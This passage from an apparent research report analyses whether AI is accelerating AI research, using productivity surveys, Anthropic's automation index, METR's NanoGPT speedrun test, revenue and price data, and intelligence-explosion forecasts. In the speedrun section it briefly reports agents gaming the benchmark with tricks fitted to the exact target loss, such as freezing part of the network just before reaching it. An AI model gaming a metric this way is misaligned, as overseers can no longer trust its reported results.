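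That result concerns early-2025 models and people who already knew their code thoroughly, so it is weak evidence about AI researchers in 2026. The gap between what people believed and what was measured is more worrying, because most of the later evidence consists of beliefs.

METR repeated the exercise in late 2025 and found an overall speed-up of about 6%, but selection bias makes this number hard to trust. Developers who gain the most from AI also lose the most when a task is assigned to the no-AI group, so they have the most reason to stay out of the trial or ignore the assignment. Losing those people or tasks biases the estimate downwards. In its February update, METR (2026) proposed shorter, more intensive experiments with better compliance and possibly higher pay, alongside observational data and questionnaires. Such trials may also get more expensive as AI improves, because working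 without it will take more and more extra effort.

### Time saved and value added

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median answers were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

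METR's example of the difference is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. The dashboard would have taken a long time without AI, but it isn't very important to her project. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose she works 40 hours a week. Without AI, an experiment takes 10 hours and a dashboard 20, so she runs four experiments and builds no dashboards. AI cuts an experiment to 8 hours and a dashboard to 1. She now runs four experiments and builds eight dashboards.

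- Her old tasks, the four experiments, now take 32 hours instead of 40, a gain of 1.25 times.
- Her new tasks would have taken 200 hours without AI and now take 40, a gain of 5 times.
- If a dashboard is worth a quarter of an experiment on average, she produces the value of six experiments instead of four, a gain of 1.5 times.

Economists call this an index-number problem. When some prices fall, shoppers buy more of the goods that have become cheaper, so the measured fall in the cost of living depends on whether it is calculated with the old basket of goods (a Laspeyres index) or the new one (a Paasche index). The true gain normally lies between the two measures. Valuing the new basket at the old prices exaggerates the gain, because shoppers would not have bought that basket at those prices. Here, the time a task takes corresponds to the price of a good.

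The relevant input to the growth model is the gain in value, meaning the extra contribution to better algorithms. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have been thinking of their new tasks, which would inflate their answers. An analysis limited to work done with an AI tool has the same bias. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for seven of its technical staff, and treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

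The next table converts the survey answers into elasticities. The calculation spreads each gain over the same 16 ECI points and assumes no gain at the start. The last column weights labour at 41%, as before.

| Reported gain | Elasticity if it applies to all research | Elasticity if it applies only to labour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, 4 times | 0.087 | 0.036 |
| METR survey, speed, 3 times | 0.069 | 0.028 |
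| METR survey, value, 2 times | 0.043 | 0.018 |
| METR survey, value, 1.4 times | 0.021 | 0.009 |

All of these are below 0.154, and the value-based answers for labour are less than an eighth of it. But most of the METR respondents don't work on frontier models, and only half regularly use Claude Code, so the 16 points apply to them only roughly.

The sample is also far from random. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR paid around 70% of participants. METR staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

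The answers to one survey question are evidence against a rising elasticity. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027, a rise of 54% in the first year and an expected rise of 25% in the second. If models gain the same number of ECI points in both years, these answers imply that the elasticity will fall by about half. However, respondents may be forecasting poorly, as people often do when a trend is exponential.

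### Anthropic's polls and its automation index

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a Slack poll of about 130 people. Its polls for the two previous Opus models, 4.5 and 4.6, each had fewer than 20 respondents. For Opus 4.6, the median answer was a twofold gain, and answers ranged from 30% to 700%.

The difference between the two polls is mostly noise, even though both concern staff at a frontier company and recent models. Both rely on self-assessment, different people answered them, and one of the samples was tiny. Taken at face value, the rise from twofold to fourfold would put the elasticity above the threshold unless Mythos Preview scored at least 4.5 points more than Opus 4.6, but that elasticity would still have to be reduced to account for the labour weight.

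METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on such surveys, because calibrated answers are difficult to get. It adds that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. This second criticism is fair under the growth model, because the feedback strength can pass 1 while people still do some of the research.

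Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses internal documents and Slack messages instead of opinions to estimate how automated the company's AI research and development is. It rates the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the work had reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

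Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this "the clearest indication yet" that AI can speed up the development of future models. The change is fast, but the index measures how far AI has spread through the work, which doesn't determine how much faster the work goes. If the 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, staff would finish all the work 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also saves time on the AL3 work, or smaller, because supervising an agent takes time. In Tadepalli's model, the index is evidence about the share of tasks that AI can perform, but not about how efficiently it performs each one. The index also has the dashboard problem if it counts tasks that nobody would have done without AI.

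A less noticed figure in the same release may matter more for the elasticity. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. To calculate the second percentage, Anthropic must have some way of measuring the compute that AI-driven research uses. If it published the share of research and development compute that goes to AI-driven research, S_K would be much easier to estimate.

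### What agents achieve on their own

Researchers can also avoid asking people about their productivity by giving AI agents a research problem and comparing their progress with what people would have achieved for the same money. Many benchmarks do this with a fixed time limit for the human baseline. Agents often make more progress than people when people have only a few hours, but fall behind when both have a large budget.

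METR (2026) turns that pattern into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget includes the cost of experiments as well as salaries or inference, so an agent that uses a lot of compute for experiments doesn't look cheaper than it is.

METR applied this method to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. To do so, it had to estimate how much human progress costs. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. METR also had an AI judge estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions, then multiplied those estimates by 1.58 because the judge had undercounted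 the contributors' hours. Both approaches gave roughly 14 to 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

The agents started from a record set in March 2026, with a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could use 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 on inference and experiments.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to improve the code, but their gains disappeared when METR re-tested them many times. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The contest's maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted only some of these changes, which accounted for 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Others were tricks fitted to the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reached it.

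By comparison, METR values the human effort behind the whole contest at around $250,000. A horizon of $3,300 also overstates what an agent saves, because at that budget people would have made the same progress for the same money. The saving is largest at some smaller budget and falls to zero at the horizon.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress, though the ranking of models is more stable. At the estimate of $2,500 for a 1% gain, Opus 4.8 has a horizon of $3,300. The horizon falls to $120 if the gain costs $1,000 and rises to $14,400, more than METR spent on any run, if it costs $10,000. The $2,500 estimate probably leaves out some effort, such as the work behind published papers that contributors borrowed from.

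Several things could make the agents look worse than they are. METR thinks its setup was inefficient, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, while the two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. Agents had also already found some of the available improvements, and by April 2026 the contest credited four recent records to them (METR, 2026). The tests left out newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. However, nobody outside the companies knows whether they train their models on this contest, which would make the agents look better than they are.

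The agents tended to improve quickly at first and then slow down sharply. This is a problem for the formula N = K × C^γ, in which doubling inference always doubles the number of effective researchers. METR explains the slowdown with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, like someone who can reach only the lower branches. Once the agent has found those improvements, running it again adds little. A more capable model can find improvements the earlier one couldn't, which brings another burst of progress until those run out too.

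If AI research works like this, estimates of the elasticity from a new model's first few weeks would be misleading. A laboratory would see rapid gains after each release and could mistake these one-time gains for a lasting rise in research effort. In METR's test, agents worked alone, but people and agents working together may find improvements that neither would find separately.

### A trial that varies capability

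Most trials so far have compared AI with no AI. Cunningham and colleagues call for one that measures the benefit of extra capability. It would give some teams a more capable model than others, while keeping the number of people, the experimental compute and the inference compute the same. The teams would choose their own tasks, and the trial would measure their progress on a research problem, so a dashboard they built would count only if it helped them make progress.

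The gap between the models has to be wide. One ECI point would raise research effort by 17% at the threshold and by 9% at an elasticity of 0.087, and ordinary differences between teams would hide an effect that small. With models ten points apart, the same elasticities would imply gains of 4.7-fold and 2.4-fold. However, a wide gap requires one group to use an old model, and the result is an average over all ten points rather than the value at the frontier, which is the one of interest.

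Adding two more groups would make the trial much more informative. The first would get extra inference compute with the same model, which would show the elasticity of research effort to inference. Dividing the elasticity to capability by that number gives γ, without relying on cost shares or on the 2023 report. The second group would get twice as much of every input. This doubles research effort by definition, so the resulting change in progress would give the parallel exponent (λ), which determines how progress responds to research effort. An estimate of λ is needed because the trial measures progress, so comparing models alone yields only λ times the elasticity to capability.

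Chan and colleagues rate trials that compare people and AI as much more work for companies than staff surveys. A frontier company could reduce that work by releasing each new model internally to a random half of its teams for the first month or two. Everyone would still have a good AI system, so staff would have less reason to drop out than developers had when METR asked them to work without AI. The two halves would have to keep their code and results separate during that time, or the teams with the old model would also benefit from the new one.

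## Revenue, prices and investment as evidence of economic feedback

The feedback strength applies when a laboratory's compute stays fixed. In practice, a company with a better model can sell more of it or raise more money from investors, and spend that money on chips and data for the next model. This second loop can speed up progress even if AI systems do no research. It is slower than the research loop, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calibration.

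The strength of economic feedback depends mainly on how much extra money a gain in capability brings in. Company revenue, token prices and economy-wide surveys all offer some evidence of this, but each also reflects factors other than capability.

### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the Jones equation to an economy with several research sectors, such as AI software, chip technology and the technology of everything else. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, make AI researchers cheaper to run, which speeds up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic links together overcome diminishing returns.

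The strength of the feedback in a single sector is a product of elasticities. With several sectors, it is the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix that contains one such product for each pair of sectors. This eigenvalue describes a mix of gains across sectors that leads to another round of gains in the same proportions, and it is the factor by which each round is larger than the last. Growth accelerates if it is above 1.

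Suppose an invented economy has two research sectors, software and chips. AI does all the software research but only 5% of the chip research, and the amount of AI labour is proportional to software efficiency times chip performance. The return to research is 0.83 in software, as in the Stockfish estimate, and 5 in chips, roughly as Bloom and colleagues' figures for semiconductors imply. The last column of the table shows the gain at which the added difficulty of research would exactly offset the extra research.

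| Sector | Extra research effort from 1% more AI labour | Return to research | Gain that this effort can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1% | 0.83 | 0.83% |
| Chips | 0.05% | 5 | 0.25% |

1. Suppose software improves by 10% and chips by 3%. AI labour then rises by about 13%.
2. The extra research can sustain a software gain of 13 × 0.83 = 10.8%.
3. It can also sustain a chip gain of 13 × 0.25 = 3.25%.
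4. Both are about 8% larger than the gains in step 1, so the eigenvalue is 1.08 and progress accelerates.

With software alone, the feedback strength would be 0.83 and progress would slow down. Automating a small amount of chip research is enough to change this, because chip research has historically had a high return. If that return were 2 instead of 5, the eigenvalue would be 0.93 and progress would still slow down.

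Davidson and colleagues get a similar result in a simulation that is calibrated to trends in AI progress and also lets output finance research. If AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. This result is conditional on that automation, so it doesn't forecast a date. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. But a ceiling on parallel research of the kind Trammell proposes could still delay the singularity.

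Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* draws on related mathematical work by two of the same economists, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. It puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The order makes sense, since a second chip factory doesn't require new ideas, though producing more chips takes far longer than improving code. These probabilities are judgements rather than estimates from data.

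### Adding money to the condition

Cunningham and colleagues use the network model to derive a condition for a company or economy that reinvests in AI. Acceleration requires the sum of three terms to be above 1:

- **Research loop:** the feedback strength with all compute fixed.
- **Training loop:** the elasticity of output to capability, times the elasticity of capability to training compute and data.
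- **Research-compute loop:** the elasticity of output to capability, times the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency, the return to research, and the combined elasticity of research effort to experimental and inference compute.

Output here can mean either GDP or one company's revenue. The condition assumes that additions to compute and data rise one for one with output, as they would if a company spent a constant share of its revenue on chips and chip prices didn't change. This assumption is more realistic for a single company than for the whole industry. One company can outbid its rivals for chips, but if every company tries to, much of the extra spending only raises prices.

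### Ten times the revenue for 15 points

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reported in August 2026 that the leading AI company's revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI. The group uses this relationship to predict when AI could replace a company's human programmers, by guessing how much revenue the company would have at that point.

The rule also implies an elasticity of revenue to capability of ln 10 ÷ 15 = 0.154. Multiplying this by 6.5, the slope of the ECI against the logarithm of training compute, gives a training loop of almost exactly 1. This is because a tenfold increase in training compute also raises the ECI by about 15 points, so revenue has been roughly proportional to effective compute. If that relationship were causal, ten times the compute would bring in ten times the revenue, which would buy ten times the compute. The company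 could then grow exponentially without improving its algorithms, and any algorithmic progress would make its growth accelerate.

But revenue and capability could have risen together for other reasons. Suppose that while the ECI rises by 15 points, the industry's number of paying customers triples, average spending per customer doubles, and one company's market share rises from 24% to 40%. That company's revenue grows tenfold (3 × 2 × 1.67). If better models caused all of this growth, the training loop is 1. If they caused only the extra spending per customer, and customers would have signed up anyway as they heard about AI, the loop is 0.30. The gain in market share may well reflect a better model, but it moves revenue from rivals without adding to the industry's total.

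Revenue also makes models more capable, because it pays for compute. The AI Futures Project itself warns that the rule does not account for changes in profit margins or in the share of compute used to serve customers, and that revenue may not be an exponential function of the ECI.

The rule also fits some companies much better than others. Epoch AI finds that the frontier ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the rule implies that revenue grows 8.6-fold a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, although the AI Futures Project expects this to slow and uses a median of five- to sevenfold for current growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI figure that AI companies' revenue grows around threefold a year, with Anthropic as an outlier. At threefold a year, revenue would grow tenfold for about every 29 ECI points.

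Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, and it is unaudited. The best full-year figures are OpenAI's $13.07 billion for 2025, from a leaked audited statement, and Anthropic's $4.6 billion, from its prospectus. US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts but allow unaudited accounts for part of a year, so Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 are probably unaudited. Annualised figures also can't be compared directly with full-year ones. If revenue grows steadily tenfold over a year, the annualised figure at the end of December is 2.6 times the year's revenue.

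### Investors' money

Revenue isn't the largest source of funds. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, about $21 billion more than its revenue. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest that output in their model can also be read as a company's budget for compute, data and researchers. That budget depends largely on what investors expect.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The loop requires money that buys chips, and this spending is closer to that than revenue is. The table converts the three growth rates into loop strengths, assuming that capability caused all of the growth, that the ECI rose by 14 points a year, and that the return to research is 1. It gives compute a weight of 59% in research effort, based on Anthropic's spending in 2025, and leaves out data.

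| Measure of money | Growth | Elasticity to capability | Training loop | Research-compute loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue | 10-fold per 15 ECI points | 0.154 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 3.8-fold a year | 0.096 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| AI companies' revenue, per Epoch AI | 3-fold a year | 0.078 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The research loop adds another 0.23 if AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive and labour has a 41% weight. All three totals are then above 1, from 1.04 in the last row to 1.82 in the first.

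If the true total had been far above 1 for two years, capability growth should have sped up. Yet Epoch AI describes the rise in the frontier ECI since September 2024 as linear. Growth could still accelerate later, because new data centres take time to build. The simpler explanation is that much of the growth in revenue and spending had causes other than capability.

Investors' expectations can raise spending years before a model earns anything, and a loss of confidence could cut spending while models are still improving. These expectations also make the elasticity hard to estimate. If investors correctly foresee a breakthrough, spending rises before capability does, and the data look the same as if money alone had produced the breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues ask for evidence on how a company's cost of raising money changes when its models improve. An unexpectedly good or bad model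 release would be a useful test, like the frost in the coffee example, as long as nothing else changed investors' minds that week.

The revenue elasticity also can't stay constant for long. Four more tenfold increases would take OpenAI's revenue from $13 billion to $131 trillion, more than the annual output of the world economy. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, revenue would reach that level in a little over four years if ECI rises 14 points a year. Growth in AI investment must slow well before then unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

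### Value that revenue leaves out

Revenue also misses consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay. Cunningham and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026), who used online choice experiments to find out how much money people would accept to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that consumer surplus substantially exceeds the companies' revenue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that annual surplus in the United States reached $172 billion by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier, and notes that most of the tools are free or nearly free.

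Consumer surplus matters a lot for measuring AI's benefits but less for the economic loop, because companies can't spend it on chips. It could become revenue later if companies raise prices or show more advertising, and investors may be paying partly for that possibility.

US consumer surplus also grew more slowly than AI companies' revenue, rising by 54% in a year while revenue roughly tripled. The figures cover different customers, since much of the revenue comes from businesses and from abroad. But the gap is a reason to doubt that revenue growth measures growth in usefulness, because revenue can rise faster than a product's value if sellers learn to charge for more of that value.

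### What a falling token price can show

Token prices could help estimate inference efficiency, whereas most estimates of algorithmic progress concern training. Once AI does the research, the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on inference efficiency. Tadepalli considers it the ideal measure for his model, so he gives an estimate based on prices half the weight in his calculation and divides the rest among three other estimates.

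The price of completing a task is the number of operations it takes, times the cost of each operation, times the seller's mark-up. Better algorithms can lower only the number of operations, which may also fall for other reasons. For example, distilling a large model into a small one, or training a small one for longer, cuts the operations per task, but part of the saving comes from extra training compute.

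Margins are the hardest part to observe. In this invented example, the price of running a fixed set of tasks falls from $1.00 to $0.20 in a year, and the cost of a chip operation falls by a factor of 1.3. The last column assumes balanced growth and a tripling of research effort.

| Gross margin at start and end | Seller's cost at start and end | Implied gain in efficiency | Implied return to research |
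|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | $0.50, $0.10 | 3.8-fold | 1.23 |
| 60%, 20% | $0.40, $0.16 | 1.9-fold | 0.60 |
| 20%, 60% | $0.80, $0.08 | 7.7-fold | 1.86 |

Customers see the same fivefold price cut in every row. A price war could therefore make a return of 0.6 look like 1.23, and the threshold for a fully automated laboratory lies between those two values.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, try to exclude profit margins by looking at open-weight models, which any cloud company can download and sell. Competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of running them. They combined archived prices with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. For the most cost-effective models, it fell five- to tenfold a year. For open-weight models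 alone, it fell about threefold a year after adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, which they attribute to better algorithms. Tadepalli uses their figure for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which is 3.22-fold with a 90% range of 1.54 to 6.75.

Competition doesn't guarantee a constant margin, though, and the hardware correction can also be wrong. It assumes that chip operations get about 1.3 times cheaper each year, but H100 rents rose by 35% between January and October 2026. If the price of a task run on H100s had fallen threefold over that period, the true efficiency gain would be 4.1-fold. The usual correction, a factor of about 1.22 over nine months, would give only 2.5-fold.

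### Why price studies disagree

Published estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices range from 7% to 900-fold, largely because the studies hold different things constant.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares two kinds of price index. A matched-model index follows the price of each model over time. If a company replaces a $10 model with a much better one that also costs $10, this index shows no change. A hedonic index estimates how price depends on capability, and uses that to measure how the price of a fixed level of capability changes. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index falls by about 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40% a year, a 1.7-fold decline. New models account for the whole difference. The average posted price of the models on sale rose over the same period.

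| Study | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues (Epoch AI) | Cheapest model at a given score, per token | From 2023 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman (Epoch AI) | Cost of completing tasks | From 2023 | About 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, at a given score | April 2024–November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
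| Zhu, hedonic index | All benchmarked models on sale, per token | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |
| Zhu, matched models | The same models over time, per token | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

Studies that follow only the cheapest model at each level of performance find that prices fall faster than studies that include every model. When Gundlach and colleagues add models that were not the best value, the estimated fall shrinks by almost a factor of two. The estimate depends even more on the level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A single "price of intelligence" or a single figure for algorithmic efficiency hides this difference.

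Token use also explains part of the disagreement. Reasoning models generate far more tokens per answer, so the price per token can fall while the price per task rises. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching a given score fell. For a laboratory that wants to use its best model for research, that rise may cancel much of the benefit of cheaper tokens.

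Zhu finds no clear evidence that the quality-adjusted price per task fell, but this doesn't refute Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold decline. Zhu applies one set of token counts, measured in mid-2026, to every earlier month, and his task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Emberson and Roodman's data. The estimated price change also depends on the period studied. Half the total change in Zhu's hedonic index came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the market, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

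His estimate is also surprisingly sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998). But under two of his three ways of handling measurement error, it removed most of the estimated annual fall, lowering it by 0.4 to 0.5 in logs. The index depends on the distances between models as well as their order, as does any rule stated in ECI points, including the AI Futures Project's. A capability scale that ranks models correctly could therefore still give the wrong revenue elasticity.

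The cheapest-model estimates seem more relevant to a growth model than the hedonic index, because a laboratory can choose the most efficient system for its own research and doesn't pay itself a mark-up. The hedonic index is more useful for turning revenue into a quantity of AI services. If revenue triples while the quality-adjusted price falls 1.7-fold, real output rises about fivefold. If the price instead falls fivefold, real output rises 15-fold.

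### Signs in the wider economy

If the economic loop became strong enough to transform the whole economy, the effects should eventually appear in national statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) proposes several tests based on whether information technology can replace other inputs. If it can, then as computing gets cheaper, it should account for a growing share of production, capital's share of income should rise towards 100%, and productivity growth should accelerate. A similar test applies to consumers. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much, its share of their spending rises. If they buy only 50% more, its share falls, and the slower-growing parts of the economy determine its overall growth rate.

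Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Some indicators, such as capital's share of income, had moved in the direction a singularity would produce, but too slowly to suggest that one was imminent. His data predate the current generation of AI, so they can't rule out a later acceleration. The tests would also give little warning. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue in 2025 was equivalent to about 0.06% of US GDP. A sector of that size could triple every year for four years and still be only about 5% of the economy.

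Surveys of companies may show changes sooner. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Yotzov and colleagues (2026) asked more than 5,000 executives about AI, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies that they expected to need slightly less labour.

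If the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will gain 42 points over those three years. An output gain of 0.8% then gives an elasticity of about 0.0002 and a training loop of 0.001. Executives may be poor forecasters, and an average across ordinary firms is weak evidence about AI companies. But the economy would have to respond to better AI about 800 times as strongly as these executives expect for the training loop to reach 1 through GDP alone. For the next few years at least, the money for a strong economic loop would have to come from AI companies' sales and from investors moving funds out of other uses.

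## How forecasts depend on parameters the data do not fix

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet speeding up on its own. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported works out to 0.087 per ECI point, below the 0.154 that acceleration requires. But other published estimates of the same inputs are much higher or lower, and some of them reverse the conclusion.

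### Changing one input at a time

In the baseline, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, the ECI rises by 6.5 points per unit of log compute, and productivity quadruples over 16 ECI points. Each row of the table changes only the assumptions listed in that row. The alternative values come from studies described earlier, except for the yearly doubling of research effort, which is invented.

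| Change to the baseline | Threshold per ECI point | Inferred value per ECI point | Feedback strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.154 | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.184 | 0.087 | 0.47 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 6-fold a year | 0.094 | 0.087 | 0.92 |
| **Algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year** | **0.073** | **0.087** | **1.18** |
| Research effort doubles each year | 0.097 | 0.087 | 0.89 |
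| Slope of 5 instead of 6.5 | 0.200 | 0.087 | 0.43 |
| Productivity gain is twofold | 0.154 | 0.043 | 0.28 |
| Fourfold gain applies only to labour, with a 41% weight | 0.154 | 0.036 | 0.23 |
| **Whole gain came with the last eight ECI points** | **0.154** | **0.173** | **1.13** |
| 10-fold algorithmic progress and a twofold productivity gain | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.59 |

With a fourfold productivity gain, the answer changes if algorithmic efficiency grows faster than about sevenfold a year. Estimates that include post-training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold, so they fall on both sides of that threshold. If the productivity gain was only twofold, efficiency would have to grow about 50-fold a year to change the answer, which no estimate of frontier progress supports. The answer therefore depends most on the true productivity gain and its timing. The rate of algorithmic progress determines the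 answer only if the staff's own estimate of the productivity gain was roughly right.

The calibration also leaves out a term that measures whether the slope between capability and compute changes as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues believe this term is close to zero. If the slope fell by 10% with every tenfold gain in efficiency, the term would be about −0.05 divided by the difficulty exponent (β). With β = 0.5, the feedback strength would have to exceed 1.09 instead of 1 for capability to accelerate.

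### Why the tenfold case may be impossible

Changing one input at a time can produce combinations that contradict observed progress. For example, tenfold algorithmic progress per year with a slope of 6.5 would raise the ECI by 15 points a year (6.5 × ln 10) without any growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier ECI has risen by about 14 points a year, including the effect of larger training runs.

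Since algorithms' yearly contribution in ECI points is the growth rate of efficiency times the slope, the feedback strength can be written as:

points per year from algorithms × gain in log research effort per point ÷ growth rate of research effort

With the baseline values of 0.087 and ln 3, algorithms would have to contribute 12.7 points a year, or about 90% of the total rise, for this to reach 1.

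The remaining 10% leaves little room for growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it kept growing 4.5-fold a year, tenfold algorithmic progress would fit a 14-point rise only if the slope were about 3.7, and the feedback strength would be 0.67 instead of 1.18. The reversal in the table holds only if frontier training compute has hardly grown lately, which is possible because GPT-5 may have used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

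### Forethought's starting estimate and adjustments

Forecasts of what happens after full automation depend on the return to AI labour in a laboratory where AI does everything, not on today's productivity gain. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this return is probably above 1.

The forecasters first had to choose a rate of progress. Efficiency doubling times ranged from 25 days for systems that play the video game Dota to 16 months for training image classifiers. For language models, one estimate was eight months for training, or a 2.8-fold gain per year. Another, based on the price of running a model, was 3.6 months, or a tenfold gain per year. The forecasters chose about six months for both training and running models, or a fourfold gain per year. The training estimate omits post-training, and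 the price estimate includes cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, turns the argument into a forecast. It starts from a return of 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, and makes five adjustments. The result, r, is the return to AI labour with experimental compute held fixed. They measure better software by the number of extra AI researchers it is worth, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

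The middle columns of the table follow their calculation. The last two show how the final estimate would change without each adjustment, keeping their assumption that the true value lies within a factor of three of the median.

| Adjustment | Multiplies r by | Median r so far | Final median without it | Chance that r > 1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 27% |
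| Post-training improves too | 1.45 | 4 | 0.8 | 41% |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 0.75 | 3 | 1.6 | 71% |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 0.56 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 84% |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 74% |

With all five adjustments, r has a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and the chance that it exceeds 1 is just under 60%. The final median is close to the starting estimate only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Leaving out either upward adjustment would put the median below 1.

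Some adjustments have more support than others. The factor of 2 is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The factor of 0.56 is the ratio of doubling times in two studies of image recognition, nine months in one and 16 in the other. Davidson and Houlden prefer the 16-month figure because it tracks a fixed level of performance, so it doesn't count algorithms that work only on bigger machines. But this measure can understate progress, so the adjustment may be too large.

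The final factor depends on a guess that software could improve by another ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls linearly to zero over that range, and that three of the ten orders will have been achieved by 2030. They acknowledge that returns could instead drop much sooner, or stay high until software is almost at its limit.

### What the simulation adds

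Davidson and Houlden simulate progress from the moment of full automation, with compute fixed. Each run works as follows:

1. Software had been doubling every three months. Divide that by the initial speed-up from automation. With their median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 11 days.
2. Multiply the time for each new doubling by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)), where p is the parallel exponent λ times the weight of labour in research. At their medians of p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last.
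3. Lower r by a fixed amount after each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit of software. Once r drops below 1, progress slows.

They repeat this with random draws for four inputs: a speed-up between 2 and 32, r between 0.4 and 3.6, p between 0.15 and 0.6, and a limit between 6 and 16 years away at the recent pace of AI progress. At least three years of progress fit into one year in 57% of runs, and into four months in 41%. At least ten years of progress fit into one year in 18% of runs.

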